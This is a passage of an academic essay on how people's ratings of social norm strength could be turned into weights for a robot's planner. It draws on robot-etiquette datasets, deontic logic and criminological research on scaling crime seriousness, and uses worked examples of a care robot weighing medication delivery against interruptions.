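All of these ratings concern people, and a household may not hold a robot to the same norms. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) asked about robots directly in *Mind Your Manners!*. Their dataset, MANNERS-DB, has 1,000 computer-generated living-room scenes with varying numbers of people, children and animals around a robot, sometimes with music playing. For each scene, 15 people rated 16 possible robot actions, including vacuuming, carrying warm food and starting a conversation, from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). Most actions appeared in two forms, one within a circle around the robot and one along an arrow.

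The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.885 for the actions in a circle and 0.851 for those along an arrow, and consider this good agreement. Alpha measures how consistently ratings rise and fall together. It can be high even if one rater's numbers are always two points above another's, so it doesn't show that people gave the same answers.

Tjomsland and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the ratings from 29 features of a scene, such as the distance to the nearest person. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.48 points for a network that learned all the actions together, 0.53 for one that learned them in two batches, and 0.63 for one that learned them one at a time. They did not compare these errors with the error from always guessing an action's average rating, so it is hard to tell whether half a point on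 a five-point scale is good. The networks received the features straight from the simulator, whereas a robot in a real living room would have to work them out from its sensors and would make mistakes.

Other researchers have since extended the data. According to *GRACE* (2024), a later version, MannersDB+, has 1,000 scenes for each of three robots and ratings of nine actions from 9,238 people. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) combined it with scenes from five office spaces, since cleaning may be fine in a crowded living room but disruptive in a meeting. They average everyone's ratings of an image into one score per action and train the robot's network to reproduce that score. As in the dictator game, an average in the middle of the scale may come from two groups with opposing views.

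For a robot with conflicting norms, the larger problem is that these ratings describe only prohibitions well. A rating of 1 for vacuuming beside a conversation suggests that people would object to it, but a rating of 5 for carrying drinks shows only that they would welcome it, not that the robot has a duty to do it. The care robot from the first section has to compare how wrong it is to interrupt with how wrong it is to deliver medication late. A rating in the MANNERS-DB format could supply a number for the interruption, but people did not rate failing to deliver something.

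### One norm, six answers

Suppose a regular visitor to a town library thinks loud talk there is a minor wrong, but knows that everybody in town insists on quiet. She answers each question honestly about the norm "do not talk loudly in a library". For the Krupka-Weber question, she gives the answer she expects from most other people, and for MANNERS-DB she imagines a robot doing the talking. The last column converts her answers to a common scale, where 1 is the strongest prohibition the format allows and 0 is the neutral point or, for Malle's words, the lowest rating.

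| Format | Her answer | Number | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no detection | yes, forbidden | 1 | 1.00 |
| Malle's words (1 to 11) | unacceptable | 7.31 | 0.63 |
| Krupka-Weber (−1 to 1) | somewhat socially inappropriate | −1/3 | 0.33 |
| Social Chemistry, good or bad (−2 to 2) | bad | −1 | 0.50 |
| Social Chemistry, cultural pressure (−2 to 2) | strong pressure against | −2 | 1.00 |
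| MANNERS-DB (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

Her answers are consistent, but the numbers run from 0.33 to 1. Part of the spread comes from how many answers each format offers. The Krupka-Weber question offers no answer between "somewhat" and "very" inappropriate, so if she expected slightly harsher answers from the others, her number would jump from 0.33 to 1. Averaging over many raters smooths out such jumps.

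It would not remove the gap between 0.50 and 1 on the two Social Chemistry questions, because the first asks how bad loud talk is and the second asks how hard people press one another not to do it. Under the definition of norm strength, the second is the better basis for a norm weight. If a designer took one norm's weight from the first question and another's from the second, the robot's ranking of the two norms could reflect the difference between the questions rather than a difference in norm strength.

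## How could a rating become a weight in a robot's planner?

Suppose a designer has asked people the right question and has a strength rating for each of a robot's norms. Before the planner can use the ratings, the designer must choose a numerical format for norms and a rule for converting ratings into weights. Malle and colleagues have published two formats, one in 2019 and one in 2020, but no conversion rule.

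### Two number lines

In the 2019 format, Malle and colleagues write a norm as

N = 𝔻(A, C)

where A is an action, C is a context, and 𝔻 is the deontic operator, which marks the action as prescribed, permitted or prohibited in that context. 𝔻 is a number that runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed).

The 2020 format has more parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community that has the norm, and C and A are again the context and the action. D is the deontic operator, and its subscript f stands for force, which is how strongly people demand that others perform or avoid A. P is the norm's prevalence. D_f can take any value from −1 (strongest prohibition) to +1 (strongest prescription). Malle and colleagues would also let a robot store D_f and P as intervals when their values are uncertain.

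The two lines are interchangeable, since D_f = 2𝔻 − 1, but neither gives a norm weight directly. A weight has to be positive, and larger for stronger norms, whereas the strongest prohibition is 0 on one line and −1 on the other. If a programmer used the 0-to-1 values as weights, the planner would apply no penalty to the most strongly forbidden acts. The weight should instead depend on the distance from the permission point, which on the 2020 line is the absolute value of D_f. The sign of D_f then determines whether the robot breaks the norm by doing A or by failing to do it.

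Malle and colleagues also want to place the robot's practical aims on this scale. "Be efficient" could be a norm with a D_f of 0.3, a mild prescription, so that the robot can compare saving time with being polite. In their proposal, the robot is penalized for breaking a norm but not rewarded for complying. Otherwise it could collect endless rewards for prohibitions it isn't violating, such as one for every object it isn't crashing into.

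A number between 0 and 1 can mean different things. Dellunde and Godo, in *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics*, attach such numbers to norms partly to help software agents resolve conflicts. When the number expresses a norm's importance, only the order matters, and the importance of two norms taken together is the smaller of the two numbers. When it expresses a probability, for example that agents will comply, the usual rules of probability apply. If 0.9 and 0.6 are degrees of importance in this sense, the first norm outranks the second. But a planner also has to judge whether a 20% chance of breaking the first is worse than certainly breaking the second, and degrees of importance give no basis for that comparison.

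### What a planner does with a weight

In the planner that Kasenberg and Scheutz built, a norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩. The weight w is a positive number, and φ is a formula in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at all future time steps", and U means "until". The norms of their simulated vacuum cleaner look like this:

| Norm | Formula, slightly simplified | Weight |
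|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬robotTalks U ¬humanTalks) | 5 |
| Do not be damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or allow them to be injured | G ¬humanInjured | 40,000 |

The formulas contain no deontic operator because the planner treats every norm as obligatory. A prescription has the form "always this", and a prohibition has the form "always not this". A designer translating a norm from the 2020 format would therefore use the sign of D_f to choose the form and its size to set the weight.

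At every time step, the planner chooses a physical action for the robot and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Keeping a norm is free. If the planner suspends one, it treats that step as if it had not happened as far as the norm is concerned, and adds the norm's weight to the running cost. The total cost of a course of action is

Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

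where the sum covers all future steps t, and γ is the discount factor of 0.99. The planner averages this cost over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the lowest expected cost.

Kasenberg and Scheutz started with a robot that had only the cleaning norm. It could not always obey this norm, because a person kept making new messes and the battery kept running down. A planner that looked only for perfect compliance could not have ranked one policy above another, since every policy would have failed. Their planner occasionally suspended the norm so that the robot could recharge, because a flat battery would have meant suspending it permanently.

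They then added the norm against damage and put a puddle in the robot's way. Vacuuming up the water would damage the robot, for a penalty of 200. The puddle would evaporate in three steps, so waiting would break the cleaning norm for that long, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. The robot waited, and if the person made a mess in the other room meanwhile, it went and cleaned that up. The broken glass and phone call examples described earlier added the remaining two norms.

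All of these choices seem sensible, but they rest on formulas and weights that Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote themselves.

The planner puts norms ahead of all other goals. A separate program can pursue the robot's ordinary tasks, but only with the actions that the norms leave open. If the care robot's noon delivery were an ordinary task, even the weakest norm against interrupting would prevent it. To be weighed against that norm, the delivery has to be a norm with its own weight, as in the proposal to treat efficiency as a norm.

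The planner also gets much slower as norms are added, because each norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations. Four norms give 16 combinations for every physical action, and the twenty leading norms that people listed for a single everyday scene would give more than a million. Malle and colleagues would have the robot activate only the norms for its current context, which reduces the number of combinations, but even one context could have too many norms for this method.

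Finally, the penalty for a violation depends on how long it lasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable, though some such device is needed to keep the penalty for a permanent violation finite. Duration causes a more basic problem for ratings, because people who rate a norm don't say whether they mean a violation that lasts one second or one hour.

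### The care robot's calculation

The simplest way to convert the ratings is to stretch or shrink the scale. The following conversion is only an illustration, and none of these papers proposes it:

weight = (mean rating − 1) / 10

The conversion maps Malle's final word ratings, which he collected on a 1-to-11 scale, to weights from 0 to 1. It assumes that a rating of 1 means no demand, and the ratios between the weights would change if the zero point were elsewhere.

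| Word | Mean rating | Weight | On the −1 to +1 line | On the 0 to 1 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | 0.93 | +0.93 | 0.97 |
| called for | 7.31 | 0.63 | +0.63 | 0.82 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | 0.53 | +0.53 | 0.77 |
| suggested | 5.36 | 0.44 | +0.44 | 0.72 |
| frowned upon | 4.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.34 |
| unacceptable | 7.31 | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.18 |
| forbidden | 10.58 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.02 |

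Suppose the ward's staff say that delivering the medication at noon is "required" and that interrupting a private conversation is "unacceptable". Late delivery then carries a penalty of 0.93 and interrupting carries a penalty of 0.63, so the robot interrupts. If the tablet is a vitamin and the staff only "encourage" punctual delivery, the penalty for lateness is 0.53 and the robot waits. If punctual delivery is "called for", the two penalties are equal and the robot can't choose between the actions from the ratings alone.

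The robot can also use the weights when it is unsure what will happen. The conversation might end before noon, in which case the robot could wait and still be on time. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of a late delivery is below 0.63 / 0.93, or about 68%.

These verdicts are reasonable, but they depend on 7.31 meaning the same for prescriptions as for prohibitions. Each participant in the final study rated only one of the two, so no one judged whether failing to do something "required" is worse than doing something "unacceptable".

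The results also depend on how the designer writes the formula. So far, a late delivery has counted as a single violation. The formula could instead count every late minute as a new violation, as the cleaning norm does with a dirty floor. With one-minute time steps and the same discount factor, delivering a "suggested" vitamin ten minutes late would then carry a penalty of about 4.2, while a one-minute interruption would still carry a penalty of 0.63. Even though no rating has changed, the robot would now interrupt a conversation about a diagnosis to deliver a vitamin.

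### A small risk of something forbidden

Suppose the robot is holding a cup of tablets, and there is a 20% chance that they belong to another patient. Giving a patient the wrong tablets is "forbidden". The robot could check with the nurse, but she is in the middle of a shift handover, and interrupting that is "frowned upon". Giving the patient the tablets has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.19, while checking is sure to incur a penalty of 0.33. The planner selects the lower penalty, so the robot gives the patient the tablets.

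With these weights, the robot would take up to about a 34% risk of a forbidden act to avoid doing something that people merely frown on. Few hospitals would accept that. The weights that Kasenberg and Scheutz chose would make the robot interrupt instead. If giving the wrong tablets counts as an injury, a 20% risk of doing so has an expected penalty of 8,000, while the interruption has a penalty of 5.

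Part of the trouble is that "forbidden" applies to norms of very different strength. A hospital may also forbid visitors to use the staff lift, and a 20% chance of breaking that rule might well be better than interrupting a handover. A weight based on the word's rating would be the same for both prohibitions, so no conversion of word ratings could get both cases right. A designer would need ratings of the specific norms.

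The robot's behaviour also depends on how ratings are converted into weights, and the ratings give no reason to prefer a linear conversion to an exponential one. On a linear scale, "forbidden" weighs only about three times as much as "frowned upon". If each extra rating point doubled the weight instead, the words would stay in the same order, but "forbidden" would weigh about 80 times as much as "frowned upon", and the robot would check with the nurse whenever the risk of a mix-up was above roughly 1%. It would also interrupt a private conversation if waiting carried at least a 13% chance of making a "required" delivery late, compared with 68% under the linear conversion.

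A designer could avoid the problem by treating some norms as absolute constraints or by making the robot ask for help. Malle and colleagues mention a hard threshold, such as a D_f below 0.5, under which the robot would have to consult a supervisor before trading norms off. The rule is puzzling as written because all prohibitions have negative values, so the robot would have to consult the supervisor about every conflict involving a prohibition but could settle a conflict between two strong prescriptions alone. If the threshold applies to strength regardless of sign, the robot would have to ask about weak norms but not strong ones, though the reverse seems safer.

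### Planning for the worst case

Another response is to keep the weights and change how the planner deals with risk. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) does this with a logic for agents that have to act on norms without knowing all the relevant facts ("doxastic" means concerned with belief). A function v gives each norm a positive whole number as its weight. The agent adds up the weights of the norms that a decision would violate and picks the decision with the lowest total. If its beliefs leave several situations possible, it uses the total for the worst of them.

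In one example, a self-driving car has an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm, with a weight of 1, requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles. Another, with a weight of 2, forbids it to move right when a cyclist is there, and it is uncertain whether there is one. Staying put carries a certain penalty of 1, while moving right could carry a penalty of 2. The planner minimises the worst-case penalty, so the car stays where it is. A planner that minimised the expected penalty would need the probability of a cyclist, and with these weights it would move the car right whenever that probability was below one half.

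Engesser and Ciabattoni argue that assuming the best case is unrealistic and that taking an average is unjustified, since the possible situations need not be equally likely. That is a fair reason when the agent has no probabilities. For the care robot with the doubtful tablets, the worst-case rule gives the result most people would want even with the linear weights, because the forbidden act counts in full at 0.96 and checking counts for only 0.33. But the rule treats a 20% risk the same as a one-in-a-million risk, so a robot that can never quite rule out a mix-up would interrupt the nurse before every delivery.

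The paper leaves the choice of weights to the designer. The exact values don't always matter. When one duty arises only because the agent has broken another, such as a duty to apologise for being late, breaking both is always worse than breaking the first alone, whatever the two weights are. But when several norms interact, Engesser and Ciabattoni write that "appropriate weights must be chosen to reflect the desired priorities", and they give no procedure for choosing them. They chose the weights of 1 and 2 in the car example themselves. They also show how to rewrite the two norms in that example so that they never apply at once and need no ranking, but the person rewriting them must already have decided that the cyclist comes first.

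They have not yet implemented and tested their method, and they contribute to the logic of norms rather than to the measurement of norms. Still, nearly a decade after Kasenberg and Scheutz listed pre-specified weights as a limitation of their planner, a new framework for the same problem also assumes that the weights are specified in advance.

### Three sources of weights

Rescaling ratings is the easiest way to obtain weights. A designer needs only a questionnaire and a formula, and can add a norm later without repeating the whole process. But as the tablet example shows, the weights depend heavily on the formula, which the designer has to base on something other than the ratings.

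A designer could instead show people two violations at a time, ask which is worse, and fit weights to their answers. The standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players from the results of their games. It gives each item i a positive strength w_i and assumes that

P(i is judged worse than j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

If 75% of people say that a late delivery is worse than an interruption, late delivery gets three times the weight of interruption in the model. A computer can fit the weights for many norms at once by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes neither these probabilities nor the planner's decisions, so the designer can set one weight to 1 and express the rest relative to it. Twenty norms make 190 pairs, but each person could judge just a few.

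The Bradley–Terry model also gives a rough check on the linear conversion. With weights of 0.96 and 0.33, it predicts that only 75% of people would call a "forbidden" act worse than a "frowned upon" one. The true share is surely higher, which suggests that the linear weights are too close together to serve as Bradley–Terry strengths.

These strengths would make poor norm weights, however, because they reflect how consistently people judge one violation to be worse than another, not how much worse they think it is. Practically everyone would agree that losing two patients' files is worse than losing one, so the model would give losing two a weight many times larger, even though most people would probably call it about twice as bad. Simple comparisons therefore can't give a planner the ratios it needs.

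Researchers could get weights by asking people to compare options that involve risk. They might ask whether the robot should certainly interrupt a handover or take a 20% chance of giving the wrong tablets, and then vary the percentage until people find the two options equally bad. If that happens at 1%, the wrong tablets should weigh 100 times as much as the interruption, because a planner that minimises the expected weight of norm violations would then also rank the two options equally at 1%. These questions are harder to answer than a rating scale, and people are not very good at judging small probabilities, but the answers would at least be about the trade-offs the robot has to make.

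The closest published proposal is the Norm-Learning Game of Malle and colleagues, in which a robot describes what it plans to do in a text-based or virtual setting and human teachers correct it. If the robot plans to walk straight through a patient's open door, a teacher might reply that announcing itself matters more. The robot then adjusts the D_f values of the two actions. If a teacher says only that one action is worse than another, the robot learns which way to move the values but not how far. Teachers may also use graded words such as "required", but the robot would still need a way to convert those words into D_f values.

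Designers could also try to infer weights from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes people's actions, along with the rewards and punishments that follow, and infers what values would explain those actions. Krupka and Weber did something similar on a small scale when they used real choices to estimate how much money people would give up to act appropriately. An advantage of this approach is that people may have to give something up when they act, which they don't when they answer a questionnaire.

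Malle and colleagues doubt that a robot can learn norms just by observing what people do. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only queueing is a norm. An observer could look for further clues, such as whether a behavior burdens the person who does it and benefits others, as queueing does, but according to their 2019 paper, no algorithm of the time could use such clues. A program that watches a classroom might also infer that the teacher keeps breaking the students' norms. Disapproval is more informative because it comes in degrees, from a raised eyebrow to shouting. But people express it less often where most of them comply, so a robot in such a community would have little to learn from.

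Another difficulty is that many of these programs learn which action is best without learning any norms, so they have nothing to attach a weight to and can't recognise when two norms conflict. Malle and colleagues note that Kasenberg and Scheutz have developed algorithms that do learn explicit norms from behaviour. But people's behaviour reflects their own interests as well as the community's demands. A nurse may enter a patient's room without knocking because she is short of time, and a robot that copied her priorities would copy the effects of her hurry as well as her norms.

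Malle and colleagues recommend starting the robot with norms that researchers have identified in advance and letting it update them through instruction, observation and feedback. Strength ratings could supply the initial weights, and researchers could then use people's choices between risky options to correct the spacing between them. The amount of correction needed depends on whether the distances between ratings reflect actual differences in norm strength.

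## Can the ratings be added and compared like quantities?

Nobody has yet shown that a planner can add up strength ratings the way it adds up penalties. The answer depends on what kind of scale the ratings form.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order, like places in a race. The runner who came second did not necessarily take twice as long as the winner. On an interval scale, differences can also be compared. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a zero that means "none", so one plank can be twice as long as another.

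| Scale | Changes that lose no information | What a planner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | anything that keeps the order | choose which of two norms to break |
| Interval | adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number | also compare averages, if every possible outcome breaks the same number of norms |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | also add up different numbers of violations, and compare a risk of breaking a norm with a certainty |

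The condition in the second row is easy to miss. Suppose one plan has an even chance of breaking either a "barred" norm or a "frowned upon" one, while another is certain to break an "objectionable" one. With Malle's final word ratings, the plans average 6.86 and 5.89, so the second is better. Adding a constant to every rating raises both averages equally, so the second plan remains better. But the care robot with the doubtful tablets breaks no norm at all if the tablets turn out to be the right ones. The planner needs a number for that outcome too, and that number is the zero of the scale.

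Malle acknowledges that researchers know too little about the properties of his scale, and asks whether the average ratings are ordinal or interval. Even an interval scale would not be enough for a planner that adds penalties, because it needs a ratio scale.

### How the zero changes the robot's choice

Suppose a robot has two plans. Plan A breaks one "barred" norm, and plan B breaks two weaker norms, one "objectionable" and one "frowned upon". The robot uses Malle's mean ratings as norm weights and picks the plan whose broken norms have the lower total weight.

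| Weights | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings as published | 9.47 | 5.89 + 4.25 = 10.14 | A |
| Ratings minus 1 | 8.47 | 4.89 + 3.25 = 8.14 | B |
| Ratings squared | 89.7 | 34.7 + 18.1 = 52.8 | B |

All three sets of weights put the words in the same order. Subtracting 1 from each rating also keeps the distances between them, but it takes two points off plan B's total and only one off plan A's. Squaring keeps the zero where it was but stretches the distances near the top. Smaller changes are also enough for plan B to win. It wins if the true zero is anywhere above 0.67 on Malle's scale, or if the designer raises the ratings to the power of 1.2 instead of 2. The rating for "frowned upon" is probably misprinted, but using 4.51 in place of 4.25 leads to the same three choices.

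Malle's questionnaires don't establish where zero is on the scale. In the final study, the lowest answer, 1, meant "a little bit", so a norm with no force should be somewhere below 1. The choice between the two plans depends on whether that point is 0.5 or 0.9, and participants had no way to indicate it. In one of the earlier studies, 1 meant "not at all prohibited". That would be a good reason to subtract 1 from those ratings, but not from the final study's.

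Comparing totals for plans with different numbers of violations therefore requires a justified zero as well as justified spacing. Some comparisons require neither. If one plan breaks a "barred" and a "frowned upon" norm, and another breaks an "unacceptable" and a "frowned upon" norm, the second plan has the lower total under any positive weights that preserve the order of the ratings. A designer could let the robot decide such cases on its own and examine the rest more closely.

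### Comparing prescriptions with prohibitions

"Called for" and "unacceptable" both have a mean rating of 7.31, but this does not show that they are equally strong. No participant rated both terms. One group judged how strongly a community wants its members to perform a behaviour, while the other judged how strongly a community tries to deter its members from performing a behaviour.

Malle assigned people to the groups at random, so it is unlikely that one group simply tended to give higher numbers. But people could still have fitted each scale to the list they were given. If the strongest prohibitions they can think of are stronger than the strongest prescriptions, the top of the prohibition scale then stands for a stronger norm than the top of the prescription scale. The labels in one study encouraged this, because the highest answers were "completely prohibited" and "very strongly prescribed".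 Both groups in that study also rated a few permission words, such as "optional", but these can only be used to align the bottoms of the two scales.

The difference could easily change what the care robot does. With the linear weights from the previous section, the penalty is 0.93 for delivering a "required" drug late and 0.63 for an "unacceptable" interruption, so the robot interrupts. If prohibitions are one and a half times as strong as prescriptions with the same rating, the penalty for interrupting rises to about 0.95 and the robot waits.

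### Crowding at the top

Ratings of strong norms bunch together near the top of the scale because raters can't go any higher. On Malle's 10-point scale, the confidence interval for "barred" (8.63 to 9.29) overlapped with the one for "forbidden" (9.06 to 9.58). The ratings for the two words separated after he added an eleventh point.

Adding one more point to the top of the scale doesn't stop strong words from being crowded together there, because someone who gives "barred" a 10 has only one number left for anything stronger. People who are unsure about "forbidden" can also rate it several points too low but hardly at all too high, which lowers its average. In the final ratings, "forbidden" is 1.11 points above "barred", and "encouraged" is 0.95 points above "suggested". These differences look similar, but the one between "forbidden" and "barred" may be much larger than the ratings suggest.

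Ratings would crowd together near the top of the scale more for specific norms than for words, because specific norms differ more in strength. A rater who gives 9 to a rule against visitors in the staff lift has almost no room left to show how much worse it is to give a patient the wrong drug. Criminologists had the same difficulty with ratings of crimes, and some of them removed the scale's upper limit.

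### How criminologists scaled the seriousness of crimes

The closest precedent for norm weights is research on the seriousness of crimes, in which researchers also tried to turn people's judgments into numbers that officials could add up.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a way to get distances from paired comparisons, in which people say, for example, whether a burglary or an assault is more serious. If people split evenly, the two items have the same position on the scale, and the larger the majority, the further apart the items are. In the standard version, which assumes that judgments of every item vary by the same amount and follow a bell curve, a majority of 75% puts two items 0.67 units apart and a majority of 98% puts them 2.05 units apart. If the assumptions hold, the method gives an interval scale. The scale has no zero, because adding a constant to every position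 would predict the same majorities.

Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang had too many offences for this method when they wrote *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), because the 141 descriptions they started with make 9,870 pairs. They wanted an alternative to the FBI's crime index, which gave a robbery that put the victim in hospital the same weight as one without injury. Police officers, juvenile court judges and students rated the offences. Some raters used scales with a fixed number of categories, but the method that mattered for the index was magnitude estimation, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens had developed to study sensations such as loudness. The rater is told that one item has the value 10, then gives 20 to an item that seems twice as strong and 5 to one that seems half as strong, with no upper limit on the numbers.

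The US National Survey of Crime Severity used this method on a much larger scale in 1977. Interviewers told 60,000 adults that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness of 10, and each person rated 25 of 204 offences. The Bureau of Justice Statistics published the results in 1985 in a report by Wolfgang and three colleagues. The report expresses every score as a multiple of the seriousness of stealing one dollar.

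The scores run from 0.2 for a child who skips school to 72.1 for a bomb that kills 20 people. That is a ratio of 360 to 1, compared with at most 11 to 1 on Malle's scale. If the strengths of a robot's norms vary anywhere near as much as the seriousness of crimes, weights set from rating scales like Malle's will make its strongest norms far too weak.

The evidence that people's answers form a true ratio scale is mixed. In 1975 Robert Figlio compared students' scores with those that Sellin and Wolfgang had collected about a decade earlier. The earlier students had given scores about twice as high, but the ratios between offences were fairly stable, as one would expect if the two groups merely used different units. But in Figlio's own study, which also included adult prisoners and juvenile detainees, the groups agreed on the order of the offences and agreed less on the distances between them.

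In another check, researchers at Stony Brook asked 40 students to express the seriousness of 30 crimes both by choosing numbers and by drawing lines. If both methods capture the same ratios, a crime with a line twice as long should get a number twice as high, which corresponds to a slope of 1 on a graph with logarithmic axes. They reported a slope of 0.98, but only after adjusting the line lengths to bring the slope to the expected value. Before the adjustment, the slope was 1.6, meaning that a line twice as long went with a number three times as high. Their second experiment is better evidence because the slope was close to 1 with or without the adjustment, but it had only 15 participants.

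### Do people add up wrongs?

Even if single crimes were rated on a perfect ratio scale, the ratings might not add up the way weights do. People might judge two crimes together to be more or less serious than the sum of their scores.

In the national survey, a bomb in a public building scored 24.5 if it injured nobody, 43.9 if it killed one person and 72.1 if it killed 20. The first death added 19.4, and the next 19 together added only 28.2. A planner that added these scores would rank two bombs that each kill one person (87.8) as worse than one bomb that kills 20 (72.1).

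The survey's scores for stolen money aren't additive either. If they were, taking $1,000 instead of $10 would raise the score by the same amount in every row of this table.

| Crime | $10 | $1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from outside a building | 1.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Robbery by force, no injury | 5.1 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Robbery at gunpoint, no injury | 9.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Robbery at gunpoint, victim in hospital | 17.9 | 21.0 | 3.1 |
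| Robbery by force, victim sees a doctor | 6.7 | 16.6 | 9.9 |

The first three rows suggest that the money matters less as the crime becomes more threatening, but the last two rows don't fit this pattern. Some of the irregularity probably comes from the survey's design, because nobody rated all 204 offences and different people may have judged the two amounts.

Ken Pease and two colleagues tested additivity more directly in 1974 by asking 286 people to compare one offence with two offences of the same type. Only 31.8% judged two offences to be exactly twice as serious, while 48.2% judged them less than twice as serious and 19.9% judged them more than twice as serious. When Wagner and Pease repeated the test with 222 people in 1978, the share who said "twice" fell to 18%, and 75.2% said "less than twice". They concluded that seriousness is not additive.

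Wolfgang and his colleagues, who describe both studies in the Bureau of Justice Statistics report, reply that such percentages don't show how far the average judgment is from the sum. They prefer a 1975 study in which Wellford and Wiatrowski had 118 Florida State University students rate events involving several offences. The students' direct ratings of these events correlated at .969 with the totals for the separate offences, with a slope of .945.

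Wagner and Pease rightly objected to the use of correlations, because the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every direct rating were half the total. The slope partly answers this objection, because it suggests that the two sets of numbers were close overall, but individual events could still be far off. The students rated one of the 20 events as 16.3 times as serious as the mildest event, while the sum of its parts made it 37.3 times as serious. A prosecutor with many cases might accept errors that cancel out on average, but a robot choosing between two plans needs the totals for those two plans to be right.

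Gottfredson, Young and Laufer ran a more controlled test in 1980. They asked 159 students at Johns Hopkins University to rate seven types of crime on an 11-point scale while the financial loss varied from $5 to $10,000. For most of the crimes, the logarithm of the rating rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the loss. The slope was 0.113 for theft, 0.047 for robbery, 0.005 for rape and 0.001 for a robbery in which the victim dies. If these are natural logarithms, increasing the loss from $5 to $10,000 adds about 4.3 points to the rating of a theft, 2.4 to that of a robbery and 0.1 to that of a fatal robbery.

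The figure for fatal robbery is weak evidence against additivity, because that crime starts at about 10.5 on a scale that ends at 11. Wolfgang and his colleagues make a similar point about the ends of category scales. The difference between theft and robbery is stronger evidence. Robbery starts at about 5.5, so the rating has plenty of room to rise, yet the money still affects it much less than it does for theft. Gottfredson (1981), in *Describing Probation Populations*, suggests that the confrontation in a robbery overrides the financial loss, and calls the assumption that the scores are additive "untenable".

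A robot can have the same problem when one act breaks several related norms. If it speaks loudly during a shift handover, it may break the norms "be quiet", "do not interrupt" and "be polite". The planner would add three penalties, while the nurses might see one rude interruption. A designer could increase the penalty for this act just by splitting one norm into two.

Gottfredson also found that raters fill in details that a description leaves out. By comparing ratings of crimes with and without a stated loss, Gottfredson estimated that raters imagined a loss of about $150 for a simple theft and about $50 for a street robbery. A rating of "do not interrupt a conversation" probably also reflects some typical amount of imagined harm. If a designer then adds a separate penalty for upsetting the patient, the robot may count the same harm twice.

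Gottfredson's own solution, in *Describing Probation Populations*, was to score probationers' offences on six separate dimensions, including bodily harm, property loss and fraud, without adding the scores into a total. On each dimension that applies, an offence gets the score of its most serious act. This gives a probation officer a useful profile of a case. A robot's planner could not use such a profile directly, because it would still need a way to compare scores for harm with scores for fraud.

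Some criminologists have questioned whether the weights matter at all. Alfred Blumstein applied average seriousness scores to the seven offences in the FBI index for 1960 to 1972 and found that the weighted and unweighted totals correlated at .9994. The Police Foundation's *Perspectives on policing* (2016) describes a similar pattern in England and Wales, where the official Crime Severity Score and the number of recorded crimes both fell between 2003 and 2011.

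Stanley Turner replied to Blumstein that most decisions in criminal justice concern individuals. A prosecutor choosing which of two defendants to pursue can't rely on a national trend, and the seriousness of each offence may decide the choice. A robot's choice between two plans is much more like the prosecutor's decision than like calculating a yearly crime total, so it does depend on the weights.

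### What could replace simple ratings?

Paired comparisons work well for ranking prescriptions and prohibitions together, because people can directly compare neglecting a duty with doing something forbidden. They also keep ratings from crowding at the top of a scale. The method assumes that all the norms can be ranked in a single order, which is false if most people consider A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Researchers can check for such cycles. To get distances as well, they must assume that a larger majority means a larger difference in strength, and the previous section explained why that assumption can fail in a Bradley–Terry model.

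Criminologists have returned to this method in recent decades. *A new approach for ranking 'serious' offences* (Francis, Soothill and Dittrich, 2001) used paired comparisons. Ramchand, MacDonald and colleagues (2009) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to data from two samples of young offenders, but based the comparisons on the order in which the offenders committed different crimes rather than on anyone's opinion. Their estimates of severity looked plausible, but the model doesn't determine what the resulting numbers measure. A robot designer would have to make sure that the comparisons were about how strongly people demand something, not how often or how early they do it.

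Magnitude estimation avoids the limited range of rating scales and gives the designer a zero point. Researchers could tell people that interrupting a phone call counts as 10 and ask them to score other violations in proportion. This assumes that people can judge ratios and use numbers consistently when they do. Someone who writes 1,000 for a medication error may mean "a hundred times as bad as the interruption" or just "extremely bad". The choice of reference item can also affect the answers, and Stevens suggested varying it or leaving it out.

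Direct trade-off questions, such as the one about tablets and handovers in the previous section, most closely match how the planner calculates. Using the answers as weights assumes that people, like the planner, weigh a violation in proportion to its probability. If the answers give a medication error 100 times the weight of an interrupted handover, a planner that adds violations will treat 100 interruptions as being as bad as one error. Researchers could ask the same people whether they agree. If they say that even 1,000 interruptions would be less bad, the weights are suitable for comparing risks but not for adding up repeated violations, and the planner needs a different rule for those.

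With lexical ordering, the robot compares its plans on the strongest norm first and considers weaker norms only to break ties. This method does not depend on the spacing between ratings or on a zero. The robot would choose plan B over plan A whichever version of the ratings the designer used, because only plan A breaks a "barred" norm.

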